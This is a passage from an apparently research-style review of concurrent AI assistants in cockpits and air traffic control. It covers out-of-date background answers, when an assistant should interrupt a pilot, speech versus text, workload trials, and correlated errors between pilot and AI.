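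The fast model might catch the mistake, since it was processing the audio when the controller spoke. But it is the less thorough of the two models, and it would have to detect that one remark on the radio invalidates a long piece of reasoning. Neither Thinking Machines' announcement nor OpenAI's system card describes a check on whether a background answer is still valid when it arrives.

The same failure has appeared in games. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) let an agent plan while the game continued. In Snake, where the player steers a growing snake around a board, the agent planned from an old position and hit a wall. As time pressure rose across three games, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1. The researchers then added a fast model that received the latest position and had access to the planner's unfinished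 reasoning. The combined system, AgileThinker, saw its score fall only from 0.90 to 0.58.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) call this the "stale state problem" in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. They tried to solve it within a single model by feeding it new observations while it was still reasoning. In Snake, this raised the reward from 56% to 94% of the maximum under the mildest time pressure they tested, but by only three to five points under greater pressure. Training that began slowly and gradually sped up made up most of the difference. AgileThinker averaged only 18% on unfamiliar tasks, against 83% for the new method, so adding a fast model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in two simple games, and they caution that the results may not carry over to other settings.

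The researchers also trained a model on games that waited for it to move. In Frogger, where a frog has to cross a busy road, it made no reasoning errors, but under the greatest time pressure it lost every game because it acted too late. A simulator test in which the aircraft waits for the model would not reveal the same weakness.

A cockpit assistant could handle out-of-date answers by time-stamping, rechecking or cancelling them, and it would probably need all three. For time-stamping, the system has to record when it obtained each fact behind an answer, using one clock for the instruments, the radio and both models. The time at which the answer arrived is not enough, because the facts behind it may be much older:

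age when used = reasoning + waiting to speak + speaking + acting

In an invented example, the ranking takes 30 seconds to compute, waits 5 seconds for a pause in the radio traffic, and takes 4 seconds to say and 10 to act on. The information is then 49 seconds old by the time the pilot has acted. Runway lengths stay the same all day, but an airspeed can be useless after two seconds, so each kind of information needs its own expiry time. OpenAI's sample code for developers attaches an identifier to each delegated answer, which links the answer to its request but doesn't show how old the facts are.

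An answer can also become wrong before it expires, as the closed runway shows. To recheck an answer, the assistant has to store the conditions it depends on, such as an open runway and enough height to reach it, and compare them with the current situation just before speaking. Ordinary software can compare numbers almost instantly, but a language model has to check whether the pilot's remark about avoiding the city rules out an airport, because ordinary software can't easily tell. That check takes time too. The checks must continue until the pilot has acted, because the runway could close just after the assistant recommends it.

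When a condition fails, the assistant should stop the background task and start again with the new facts. The old task may already have finished, so the system must also recognise and discard its answer. But the height of a climbing aircraft changes constantly, so a system that restarts after every change will never finish. It should restart only for changes that could alter the ranking, though identifying them may require some of the same reasoning as a restart. Cancelling a task also doesn't undo actions already taken. If the assistant has told air traffic control that the aircraft is heading for the closed airport, someone has to call back and correct the message.

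## When an assistant should speak without being asked

A full-duplex assistant can start talking at any moment, so its designers have to decide when interrupting is worthwhile. Pilots have long had to make the same decision with each other. Most of the evidence therefore comes from human crews and from simulator experiments in which air traffic control interrupted pilots. Very little comes from pilots working with an AI assistant.

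### Why pilots talk in turns

Pilots near an airport share a half-duplex radio channel with the controller and with each other. When the controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats the important parts, such as the altitude or the runway, and the controller listens for mistakes. This exchange, called a readback, requires people to take turns because the controller can't check a message without hearing it.

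On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the same foggy runway at Tenerife. The KLM captain began his take-off while his first officer was still reading back a clearance that covered the route but not the take-off. The first officer added that they were "at take-off", and the controller apparently understood that they were waiting in position. The controller said "OK" and then told them to stand by, but at the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, so the KLM crew heard only "OK" and almost four seconds of squeal. The aircraft collided, and 583 people died.

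A radio that carried both messages clearly might have prevented the collision, but the KLM crew had another chance to avoid it. Seconds later, they could hear the Pan Am crew promise to report when they had left the runway. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain said it was, and the take-off continued. Nothing masked the flight engineer's words, but a question was not forceful enough to stop the captain. An assistant with such an urgent warning should probably state the danger and the action needed, as in "stop, aircraft on the runway".

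Pilots also take turns speaking inside the cockpit, where no radio forces them to. In *Talking without overlap in the airline cockpit*, Nevile observed that crew members rarely talk at the same time, although their work gives them many opportunities to. They learn to avoid it during training. In the title of a later chapter, *Being out of order* (2008), Nevile calls overlapping talk "evidence of trouble" in pilots' work. An assistant that regularly talked over its pilot would therefore break a habit that crews rely on, and might make real trouble harder to notice.

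Pilots who take turns can still speak unasked. In *Action in time*, Nevile describes how, when one pilot is late with an action, the other can prompt it with a phrase that begins with "and", such as "and the landing gear" (an invented example). The "and" makes the action sound like the next routine step, so the prompt doesn't draw attention to a lapse. An assistant could easily copy the wording, but it would be harder for it to distinguish a pilot who has forgotten the landing gear from one who is waiting for the speed to drop.

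Aviation also restricts what crews talk about. In 1981, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred crews from activities unnecessary for safety during critical phases of flight, which include most flying below 10,000 feet. This "sterile-cockpit rule" excludes gossip and announcements about the scenery, but an assistant could follow it by talking only about the flight and still talk too much.

### Interruptions, overlaps and alerts

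An overlap occurs when two parties talk at once. An interruption is an event that draws a person away from a task before they finish it. An alert is a signal about a condition, such as low oil pressure.

An assistant that waits for a pause before speaking can still interrupt, because a silent pilot may be concentrating on something such as working out a descent. Overlapping speech isn't always an interruption, as when a pilot says "yeah" while the assistant is talking.

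McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, regard every alert as an interruption, however important. One of their examples is Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, whose operators typically receive several alerts a minute. Their view is a useful warning to designers, but it is a little too broad, because a pilot who notices an amber light and leaves it for later has only glanced away for a moment.

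### What interruptions do to pilots

*Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt, 1998) analysed 107 reports that US pilots had filed about incidents involving competing tasks. Crews had neglected 21 types of routine task while attending to something else. In 69% of cases they had failed to monitor either the aircraft or the pilot who was flying or taxiing it. Communication was the most common distraction and contributed to 68 of the 107 incidents. Most of the conversations were about the flight, but many could have waited.

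In one report, a captain was explaining the arrival procedure to a new first officer, who was flying by hand. The first officer didn't level off at 12,000 feet and went 400 feet too low. The captain, distracted by his own explanation, hadn't noticed that the speed brakes were out. Dismukes and colleagues point out that conversation takes a lot of attention, partly because people have to hold a reply in memory until their turn comes. An assistant that required strict turns would add to that burden.

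The reports can't show how dangerous conversation is, because nobody counted the flights on which crews talked without harm. Pilots are also more likely to report an error that a controller could see, such as a wrong altitude, than a missed checklist item. Silence can also be dangerous. In a review the paper cites, US accident investigators found that a failure to monitor or challenge the pilot flying had contributed to 31 of 37 airline accidents.

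*Investigating Interruptions* (Latorella, 1999) reports an experiment in which fourteen airline pilots flew approaches in a NASA simulator similar to a Boeing 737. While they worked through their procedures, air traffic control called with new tasks, such as entering a different runway in the flight computer. The pilots made 53% more errors in a procedure when a call interrupted it, and about one error for every six new tasks. By mixing the two jobs, they finished only 1.6 seconds sooner than if they had done them separately, a difference that could be due to chance.

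Pilots made more errors in the procedure after an interruption between two unrelated steps than after one between related steps, although a designer might expect the gap between unrelated steps to be the safest place for a message. Perhaps finishing the first unrelated step gave pilots no reminder of the second. Calls close to the ground also caused more trouble than calls at 18,000 feet. Pilots took about 1.3 seconds longer to begin the new task, and then made 51% more control inputs per second before they returned to the procedure.

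Pilots must answer a controller but can ignore an assistant, so an assistant's messages might do less harm than the controllers' calls in Latorella's study did. But an assistant could talk far more often than a controller.

An interruption may cause harm only after it ends. McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit whose checklist was interrupted when a controller called with new taxi instructions and a wind-shear warning. The crew never returned to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed. The aircraft had a warning system for this mistake, but the system had no electrical power. The controller's call was useful, and a spoken reminder about the flaps a minute later would have been useful too.

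### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane distinguished four ways to decide when to interrupt someone and compared them in an experiment with 36 people. Participants played a game in which they had to catch cartoon characters jumping from a building and bounce each one three times, while the computer kept giving them shapes to match by colour or form. They practised for about an hour, then played rounds of four and a half minutes each.

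| Method | How it worked in the game | Result | With a failed engine, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The matching task replaced the game at once | Players did the most matches, and soonest, but made more mistakes | The assistant says at once that the second engine is losing oil pressure |
| Negotiated | A flash announced the task, and the player chose when to start it | Players saved the most jumpers but left matches late or undone | A chime sounds, and the pilot asks for the list of airports when ready |
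| Mediated | The computer waited until few jumpers were on the screen | Players did moderately well on every measure | The assistant waits until the pilot has steadied the aircraft |
| Scheduled | The computer changed tasks every 25 seconds | Players switched tasks least often but paid for it on the other measures | The assistant reports its progress once a minute |

No method was best at everything. Players who controlled the timing did well at the main task but put off the interruptions, and a pilot might also put off an urgent warning.

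McFarlane's results only partly apply to a talking assistant. In all four versions, the matching task covered the whole game while the game continued, so players had to alternate between the two. A pilot who is listening to a message can still see the instruments. McFarlane also told players that the two tasks were equally important, whereas an engine fire matters more than a list of airports. A cockpit assistant could use a different method of interrupting for each kind of message. Crews already do this to some extent. The callout a thousand feet before an assigned altitude is a scheduled interruption, and a fire bell is an immediate one.

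### A threshold for speaking

Mediation needs a rule for choosing when to speak. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived one for LookOut, an assistant that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

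The same reasoning works for speech. The pilot either needs a message or doesn't, and the assistant either speaks or stays silent, which makes four possible outcomes. Let p be the probability that the pilot needs the message. The average value of each choice is then:

value of speaking = p × (speaking when needed) + (1 − p) × (speaking needlessly)

value of silence = p × (silence when needed) + (1 − p) × (silence when not needed)

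The assistant should speak if the first value is larger, so only the differences between them matter. Let B be the benefit of speaking over staying silent when the pilot needs the message. Let C be the cost of speaking over staying silent when the pilot doesn't. Speaking is better if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

speak if p > C ÷ (C + B)

Suppose that B is 10. (All the values in these examples are invented.) In quiet cruise, a needless remark is a small nuisance, so C is 2 and the threshold is 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. The assistant should speak if there is at least a one-in-six chance that the pilot needs the message. If the pilot is struggling to keep the aircraft straight, the same remark could make them miss something important, so C is 8 and the threshold rises to 8 ÷ 18, or 0.44.

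The assistant can also ask a question such as "Do you want airports?" A short question disrupts the pilot less than an unwanted list, but it briefly delays the list if the pilot does want it. Suppose asking has a value of −2 when the pilot doesn't need the list and 6 when they do. For the busy pilot, the assistant should then stay silent if the probability that the pilot needs the list is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and 0.6, and read out the list if it is higher.

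An assistant can also wait before it speaks. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long email than a short one before LookOut offered its help, and he built that delay into the system. A cockpit assistant would also have to consider how soon the pilot needs the information. If the pilot will have steadied the aircraft in 15 seconds, C may fall from 8 to 2 while the list of airports loses almost none of its value, so the assistant should wait. It should give a warning about high ground immediately, because the warning could be worthless 15 seconds later.

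### Whether a busy pilot needs more help or less

Pilots are often busy because something has gone wrong, which may be when a message is most valuable. The rising threshold therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an assistant should talk less to a busy pilot. If the engine failure doubles B from 10 to 20 while C stays at 8, the threshold falls from 0.44 to 0.29. If B rises to 40, the threshold returns to 0.17, its value in cruise.

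The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so workload changes it only by changing that ratio. Horvitz allowed for a higher threshold when the user is concentrating on something else, because unwanted help then does more harm, and a lower one when the user is in a hurry, because missing help then does more harm. An overloaded pilot is also more likely to have missed something, so p may rise, but even a message the pilot needs takes attention to understand, which reduces B.

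The objection is therefore right that high workload alone is no reason for silence. The assistant should judge each message separately, which a single "do not disturb" setting would not do. With C at 8, a warning that the second engine is losing oil pressure might have a B of 100, and the assistant should give it if the probability that the pilot needs it is above 0.07. If a ranking of airports has a B of only 4 at that moment, the probability has to exceed 0.67.

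A low threshold causes many false alarms, and the formula leaves out their effect on later warnings. If the assistant gave the oil-pressure warning every time the probability was just above 0.07, about 25 out of 27 warnings would be needless. Each decision would be correct by itself, because the useful warnings are worth so much. But a pilot who has heard 25 false alarms may ignore the next warning, in which case B is much smaller than the designer assumed.

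The values of B and C are also hard to estimate. LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. A pilot can't do that in an emergency, so an airline or manufacturer would have to set them in advance for each type of message, and would misjudge some situations.

Pilots expect such misjudgements. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot. All four pilots could imagine useful assistants, but they warned of systems that save work when there is little to do and add it when there is a lot. One complained of an assistant that responds to every action by asking what the pilot is doing. He also expected alerts prepared for one mission to become "a pain" when the mission changed and they no longer fit. In Horvitz's terms, such an assistant estimates p poorly, and changing the threshold will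 not fix that.

### An assistant that narrated its checklist

*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, April 2026) reports on a prototype for a situation close to the engine failure described earlier. Four professional pilots each flew a simulated Airbus A330 alone, as if their colleague were incapacitated. When the oil in one engine became too hot, the system began working through the shutdown checklist by itself. It paused for five to ten seconds before each action so the pilot could check or stop it.

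The researchers varied how the system told the pilot what it was doing. It could show the steps and a countdown on a display, read out its actions and the time remaining, or move the throttle lever. Two pilots tried each method separately, and the other two also tried them in combination. After every scenario, the researchers interviewed the pilot for about 20 minutes.

The pilots objected to the narration mainly because it could cover other sounds, especially calls from air traffic control. One called the voice calming but said that a pilot coordinating a descent by radio wouldn't take in what it said. They wanted the assistant to save speech for important events, and generally preferred chimes for routine progress. One pilot did like the voice, but wanted to be able to silence it while he was thinking. Saunders and colleagues concluded from the interviews that the narration had made pilots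 more aware of what the system was doing.

An assistant that acts without speaking can also interrupt pilots if they have to keep checking it. One of the pilots said he was spending part of his capacity watching the computer "because it's not telling you what it's doing". When it handed back a half-finished checklist, he also had to work out where to begin.

The study had only four pilots and didn't measure their performance, so it is good evidence of what pilots may dislike, but not of how much harm narration does. The researchers didn't compare the system with one that took turns. The system also wasn't very concurrent by the definition used here, since it ran on timers and any outside intervention switched it off completely. Some of the complaints about the voice may have been about the pace. Pilots said they would have arranged the descent and called air traffic control before shutting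 down the engine, and a narrator that describes the wrong step at the wrong time is bound to be irritating. Pilots might have found the same voice more welcome if the system could have postponed the shutdown when asked.

### Speech or a silent display

An assistant can avoid masking the radio by showing its message on a screen. The best evidence on this choice comes from data link, which sends controllers' instructions to the cockpit as text. *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance*, Latorella's second report on her simulator experiment, compares spoken and written instructions that interrupted pilots while they listened to a recording about airport conditions or read a status page. A brief sound announced each written message. The table gives averages per interruption.

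| Pilot's task | New instruction | Errors in the procedure | Errors in the new task | Seconds from acknowledging to starting the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Speech | 0.96 | 0.14 | 12.0 |
| Listening | Text | 0.29 | 0.25 | 23.7 |
| Reading | Speech | 0.39 | 0.43 | 10.2 |
| Reading | Text | 0.21 | 0.11 | 11.0 |

Spoken instructions disrupted the procedure most when the pilot was already listening to something. Text avoided much of this disruption, but pilots who were listening then took about twice as long to start on the new instruction. That delay is worth accepting for a list of airports, but not for a warning about high ground. Latorella used a significance threshold of 0.10 rather than the usual 0.05, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

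Text also did well in other experiments. Helleberg and Wickens (2003), in *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance*, had 15 flight instructors fly a simulator alone and look out for other aircraft while receiving instructions as speech, text or both. A later study, *Auditory, visual and bimodal data link displays* (2013), combined its own results with theirs and those of another team. The combined results favoured text, with or without speech, over speech alone. Speech had a very small advantage on only one measure, the time pilots spent with their heads up.

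A spoken message also has to be short. *Checklist interruption and resumption*, a study of 14 crews in a simulator, found that the length of interruptions mattered but their number did not. For example, the assistant could say "nearest runway closed" and leave the details on the screen, so the pilot could read them when free from the controls, without remembering the message or asking for it again.

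Splitting messages between speech and text causes problems when they come quickly. In *Re-examination of Mixed media Communication*, an experiment on air traffic controllers' messages to pilots, spoken exchanges took longer when messages came close together and some were sent as text, and pilots asked for clarification of spoken messages more often. An assistant that uses both should therefore leave time between messages where it can, and pilots should know in advance which kinds of message will be spoken.

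## Whether working in parallel lowers workload

An assistant that works alongside a pilot can take over some jobs, but the pilot then has to monitor it. Workload falls only if the assistant saves the pilot more effort than monitoring takes. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing pilots or air traffic controllers with and without an assistant, usually in simulators and with fewer than 25 people. None of the trials below compared a concurrent assistant with a turn-taking version of the same system, so their evidence about concurrency is indirect.

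### The case for expecting less work

The argument that a concurrent assistant lowers workload has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The assistant takes over part of the task.
2. The part that remains demands less of the person than the whole task did.
3. Supervising the assistant and coordinating with it cost the person less than they saved.
4. Therefore, the person's workload falls.

A simple sum expresses the same idea:

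change in workload = supervising + coordinating − work saved

Some assistants save no work directly because they only advise. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these. One, called FETA, tracks a pilot's eyes and says "check speed" if the pilot hasn't looked at the airspeed for an unusually long time. The pilot still has to check the speed, and also has to listen to the prompt. When five professional pilots tried FETA in an Airbus A320 simulator, it drew their eyes to the right instruments but slightly increased their workload in the simpler scenarios.

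Another assistant, HARVIS, advises pilots when to abandon an unsafe landing approach and try again. Seven pilots made this decision more accurately and at better times with HARVIS, but their overall workload didn't fall significantly. An assistant can therefore be useful even if it doesn't reduce the pilot's workload.

An assistant that takes over one job doesn't necessarily make the remaining jobs easier. If it makes the radio calls after an engine failure, the pilot still has to hold the nose straight with the rudder. Employers can also fill the time an assistant frees, for example by removing the second pilot or giving each air traffic controller more aircraft. Trials that compare a lone pilot with and without an assistant can't show whether the assisted pilot would have as little to do as each pilot in today's two-pilot crews.

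### Dividing aircraft between a controller and an AI

Supervising the AI added work for air traffic controllers in a trial of CODA, a European research system that transfers flights from a controller to an AI when the controller is busy or soon will be. CODA decides when to do this based on traffic, upcoming tasks and the controller's mental state, which it estimates from signals such as brain activity. Four controllers tested it in a realistic simulation in Madrid in March 2025. They had to approve each transfer in one setting, while in the other CODA transferred flights automatically and the controller could take them back.

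The arrangement was concurrent because the controller and the AI handled different aircraft at the same time, and the controller could change how the aircraft were divided as they worked. The approval step was a short turn within this concurrent work. The trial had no condition in which the two took turns handling traffic.

Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports that stress and fatigue fell and vigilance and situation awareness improved, but mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. With only four controllers, the trial could easily have missed a modest reduction in workload.

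An earlier project notice, CODA (2025), did report improvements in workload, but it also covered a workshop and a smaller simulation. The improvement may have come from one of those, or it may have been too small to be statistically significant. Bonelli's account is better evidence about the final trial because it reports each measure separately.

Controllers have to monitor the AI's aircraft partly because all the aircraft share the same airspace. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs, and any pair might come too close. If the AI takes four aircraft and prevents conflicts among them, it removes only six pairs from the controller's job, because each of those four could still conflict with any of the controller's eight. Controllers can dismiss most pairs at a glance, but handing over a third of the aircraft still removes much less than a third of this work.

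CODA's designers don't intend to hand over even those six pairs. According to *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026), the controller remains solely responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and CODA takes only less critical work. Giving the AI the aircraft that are just passing through and don't affect other traffic, an option Bonelli mentions, would reduce the monitoring. But those aircraft also need the least attention from a controller, so handing them over saves less work.

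How much work it takes to supervise an AI also depends on trust. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, warn that people who trust an AI too little may have to check its work on top of doing their own. People who trust it too much become complacent and may report a low workload because they have stopped checking, so a lower reported workload doesn't by itself show that an assistant is working well.

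### Why a map may interfere less than a voice

Coordination costs more when it competes with what the pilot is already doing. The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed multiple-resource theory to explain why some pairs of activities are so much harder to combine than others. According to the theory, people have several partly separate mental resources, and activities interfere more when they need the same ones. Wickens distinguished resources in four ways:

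- seeing and hearing
- handling words and handling spatial information, such as positions on a map
- taking in and thinking about information, and responding to it by hand or voice
- central vision, which people need for reading, and peripheral vision, which helps them sense movement and orientation

In a version of the theory meant for calculation, Wickens added two quantities:

predicted interference = total demand + conflict over shared resources

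Total demand is the combined difficulty of the two activities, and conflict is how much they need the same resources. Two demanding activities can therefore interfere even if they share few resources. The table applies the theory to the pilot with the failed engine, on the assumption that the messages are about equally difficult to understand.

| What the pilot is doing | What the assistant adds | What they share | Predicted interference |
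|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to air traffic control | A spoken list of airports | Hearing and words | High |
| Talking to air traffic control | A written list of airports | Words | Medium |
| Talking to air traffic control | A map with the reachable airports in green | Very little | Low |
| Holding the nose straight by instruments | A spoken list of airports | Very little | Low |
| Holding the nose straight by instruments | A map with the reachable airports in green | Central vision and spatial thinking | High |

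During a radio call, a pilot can glance at a map more easily than listen to the assistant. But a map is a poor choice while the pilot is watching the instruments to keep the aircraft straight. During an engine failure, the pilot may have to use the radio and watch the instruments at once, which leaves no good way to deliver a long message. The assistant can still compare airports in the background, because this doesn't require the pilot's eyes, ears or attention until it reports the result.

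Latorella's simulator experiment, described earlier, only partly supports the theory. The advantage of text for pilots who were listening fits the theory, but its smaller advantage for pilots who were reading doesn't, unless it was due to chance. Text may also have helped because pilots can wait to read it until they are ready, but have to listen to speech when it comes.

Some designers have tried to use senses that are less busy. Causse and colleagues note that FETA's spoken alerts might interfere with calls from air traffic control, and that its developers suggested visual signals or touch instead. A more recent assistant, FOCUS, slowly brightens and dims the cockpit lighting to guide a stressed pilot's breathing, and simulates a calm heartbeat through a wristband. Five pilots who tried it in a simulator found it acceptable, but their responses don't show whether the signals disturbed their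 other work.

### Average workload and peak workload

An assistant can lower average workload while adding work to the busiest minute. The table gives an invented example of how many seconds of work the pilot should do in each of the first five minutes after an engine failure.

| Minute | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 25 |
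| 5 | 40 | 20 |

Over the five minutes, the work fills 83% of the pilot's time without the assistant and 63% with it. In the first minute, the assistant makes a radio call that would have taken the pilot ten seconds, but the pilot spends 20 seconds following and checking what it does. The work for that minute rises from 117% of the time available to 133%. The pilot might truthfully say afterwards that the assistant reduced the workload overall, even though it made that first minute, the most dangerous one, harder.

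The pilots' complaint about systems that add work at busy times dates back to at least the 1980s, when the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener called such systems "clumsy automation". A flight computer needs little attention in cruise, for example, but if a controller changes the runway during the descent, the pilot has to reprogram it while also preparing to land. Delegating a task to an assistant can cause the same problem. The pilot has to decide what to hand over, supply any information the assistant lacks and check that it has interpreted the request correctly, all when time is shortest.

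An assistant can save the most work when people are busiest. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz note in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* that dealing with failures places the highest demands on a crew, and argue that an assistant can help by automatically gathering and combining the relevant facts. Bonelli reports that CODA reduced conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. FETA slightly increased workload in simple scenarios, but in harder ones it tended to improve situation awareness and heading accuracy. These results measure performance more than workload, but they count against the idea that automation always helps least when people are busiest.

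One scenario in CODA's trial had two sharp peaks in traffic, which made it well suited to measuring peak workload separately from the average. But Bonelli reports only one overall finding for mental workload, so it is unclear whether the controllers had fewer conflicts at the peaks because they were less busy or because they performed better while working just as hard.

### Asking permission at the busiest moment

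If an assistant asks before taking over a job, the pilot has another decision to make, and if it doesn't ask, the pilot has to notice what has changed. DARWIN, a European project on cockpit assistants, tested both approaches. In June and July 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) put 19 commercial pilots in a simulator with a "teaming display" that listed the pending jobs and showed whether the pilot or the assistance systems should do each one.

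In one variant, the pilot had to agree to every change in who did what, and the display showed several options for each decision. In the other, changes took effect automatically, and the display showed a single recommended solution that the pilot could accept or reject. Both variants let the pilot and the systems do separate jobs at the same time. Requiring the pilot's agreement meant that they took turns when reallocating jobs, but not when doing them.

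Comparing the two variants would be the closest these trials come to testing concurrent against turn-taking interaction, but it couldn't isolate the effect of timing because the variants also showed different numbers of options. Pilots faced four situations with and without the display, and DLR recorded their workload, situation awareness, eye movements and decisions about tasks. DLR's initial finding was that the display can support a pilot flying alone, but it gave no workload figures.

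DARWIN also tested a digital co-pilot in a real light aircraft. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) describes four flights in Italy with four test pilots. The crews acted out emergencies such as a drowsy pilot or a sick passenger, and the system took over jobs such as suggesting a diversion or contacting air traffic control. A project summary, DLR's *DARWIN*, says the flights confirmed that the system can reduce workload, but again gives no figures. Four flights are enough to show the equipment works in the air but are weak evidence of how much it reduces workload.

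An assistant could avoid asking for permission at the worst moment by asking earlier. CODA predicts traffic and the controller's mental state so that it can do this. It predicted workload and fatigue reasonably well, but stress and vigilance less accurately. DARWIN's Task Load Monitor predicts the load along a planned route with high accuracy, according to CORDIS, but its developers still need to understand multitasking under high demand and the mental effort of switching between unrelated tasks, both of which matter most when workload peaks. Prediction works better for a busy arrival than for an engine failure, which gives little or no warning. For sudden emergencies, pilots would have to agree before the flight which jobs the assistant may take over without asking.

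### Larger trials without workload results

DLR (2025) described a trial from another European project, JARVIS. In September and October 2025, 21 commercial pilots tested AIR-DA, an assistant developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing. During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA listened to the pilot's radio exchanges with air traffic control while the pilot worked. It then supported decisions in cruise and preparations for landing. Each pilot flew three situations with and without AIR-DA, and DLR described no turn-taking condition.

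The trial covered phases of flight with very different demands, so its results could show whether AIR-DA helps at busy times or mainly in quiet cruise. DLR was still evaluating the data when it described the trial, and so was the project team, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. Neither DARWIN nor JARVIS appears to have since published workload figures from its simulator trial.

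Stanford University and the US Air Force have tested an assistant in a business jet. According to FlightGlobal, 24 test-pilot students flew a Learjet 25 with and without it, and the researchers studied how the students managed their workload and diagnosed ambiguous failures. The researchers used a simulator for cascading failures too dangerous to attempt in flight. They were still analysing the results when Beach (2026) described the project for Stanford.

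### Better-balanced workload but more errors

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measurably changed pilots' workload, but the changes didn't lead to better work. Eight pilots carried out nine procedures from a preflight checklist in a virtual Black Hawk helicopter. Sensors on the forehead tracked blood oxygen in the brain, and software used the readings to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or at a good level. A language model then adapted how it presented guidance, giving an overloaded pilot brief visual cues, such as a ghostly hand pointing to the right switch, and an underloaded pilot more detail.

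Pilots worked with this adaptive guidance, with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and with only the checklist and error alerts. The system monitored the pilot continuously, but it offered a tip only if ten seconds had passed since the last correct action and the pilot hadn't started another. It therefore mixed the two modes, monitoring concurrently but usually waiting for a pause before communicating. The experiment had no separate turn-taking condition.

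Pilots' working memory was at a good level more often with adaptive guidance than with random guidance or the checklist alone. Attention didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Perception was best with random guidance, followed by adaptive guidance and then the checklist alone. The language model often confused attention problems with perception problems, which may explain why adapting to them helped so little.

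Pilots also made about 55% more errors with adaptive guidance than with the checklist alone. Wen and colleagues suggest that the pilots became complacent and concentrated less when they had tips to rely on. The difference in completion time was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says that pilots finished faster, and Causse and colleagues repeat this.

The system never took over any checklist steps, so the experiment tested whether guidance makes a task easier, not whether sharing the task does. A pilot in a parked helicopter also has time to recover from a mistake. With only eight pilots, the size of the increase in errors is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to measure errors as well as workload.

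### When there is too little to do

Too little work can be as much of a problem as too much, because a bored pilot may stop paying attention and be slow to take over. An assistant that removes jobs during a quiet cruise could make the flight less safe even if it does every job well. AdaptiveCoPilot responds to underload by giving the pilot more information, but an extra weather report may not keep a bored pilot as involved as a task would.

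MINIMA, an earlier European project, gave air traffic controllers more to do instead. MINIMA's *Evaluation Results* describes trials in November 2017 with a highly automated system for managing arriving aircraft. The researchers estimated the controller's mental state from brain activity and other physiological signals, and the system activated tasks for the controller based on that estimate to keep performance high.

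DARWIN's digital co-pilot instead takes jobs away from a drowsy pilot. Both approaches can make sense because workload depends on the person's capacity as well as the task's demands. A pilot drowsy from boredom may need a job to do, while one exhausted after a long night needs fewer, so an assistant that detects only drowsiness could easily choose the wrong remedy.

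## Whether working in parallel catches errors or spreads them

An assistant that works alongside a pilot may detect a problem the pilot has missed, but it may also lead the pilot to adopt its mistakes. One small simulator study of airline pilots comes close to directly comparing parallel work with turn-taking on this point. The other evidence comes mainly from doctors and emergency dispatchers, and much of it concerns when people see a machine's advice, a narrower question than whether person and machine work at the same time.

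### What a second checker adds

Suppose a pilot misses 10% of problems and an assistant also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. Real misses tend to coincide. When the two have the same miss rate, the formula is:

both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between the pilot's misses and the assistant's, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same problems. With a correlation of 0.3, both miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7% of problems.

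| Correlation between misses | Problems both miss | Chance that the pilot misses a problem the assistant has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the assistant still catches almost two-thirds of the problems the pilot misses, so it is well worth having. But a designer who assumed independence would expect one problem in a hundred to go undetected, when the actual rate would be nearly four in a hundred.

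A person and an AI assistant can miss the same problem for two reasons. They may share a cause of error, such as a faulty airspeed sensor that misleads both or a rare failure that neither has seen before. Or one may see the other's conclusion and stop looking. Changing when the assistant gives advice can change how much they influence each other, but it doesn't remove shared causes of error.

### Who judges first

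Influence often takes the form of anchoring, where people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. If that answer is wrong, anchoring leads to overreliance.

If a turn-taking assistant goes second, the pilot's initial judgement is independent of it. A concurrent assistant that shares its thinking as it goes gives the pilot something to anchor on from the start. But the pilot can also object to a wrong assumption before it shapes the rest of the assistant's plan. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger.

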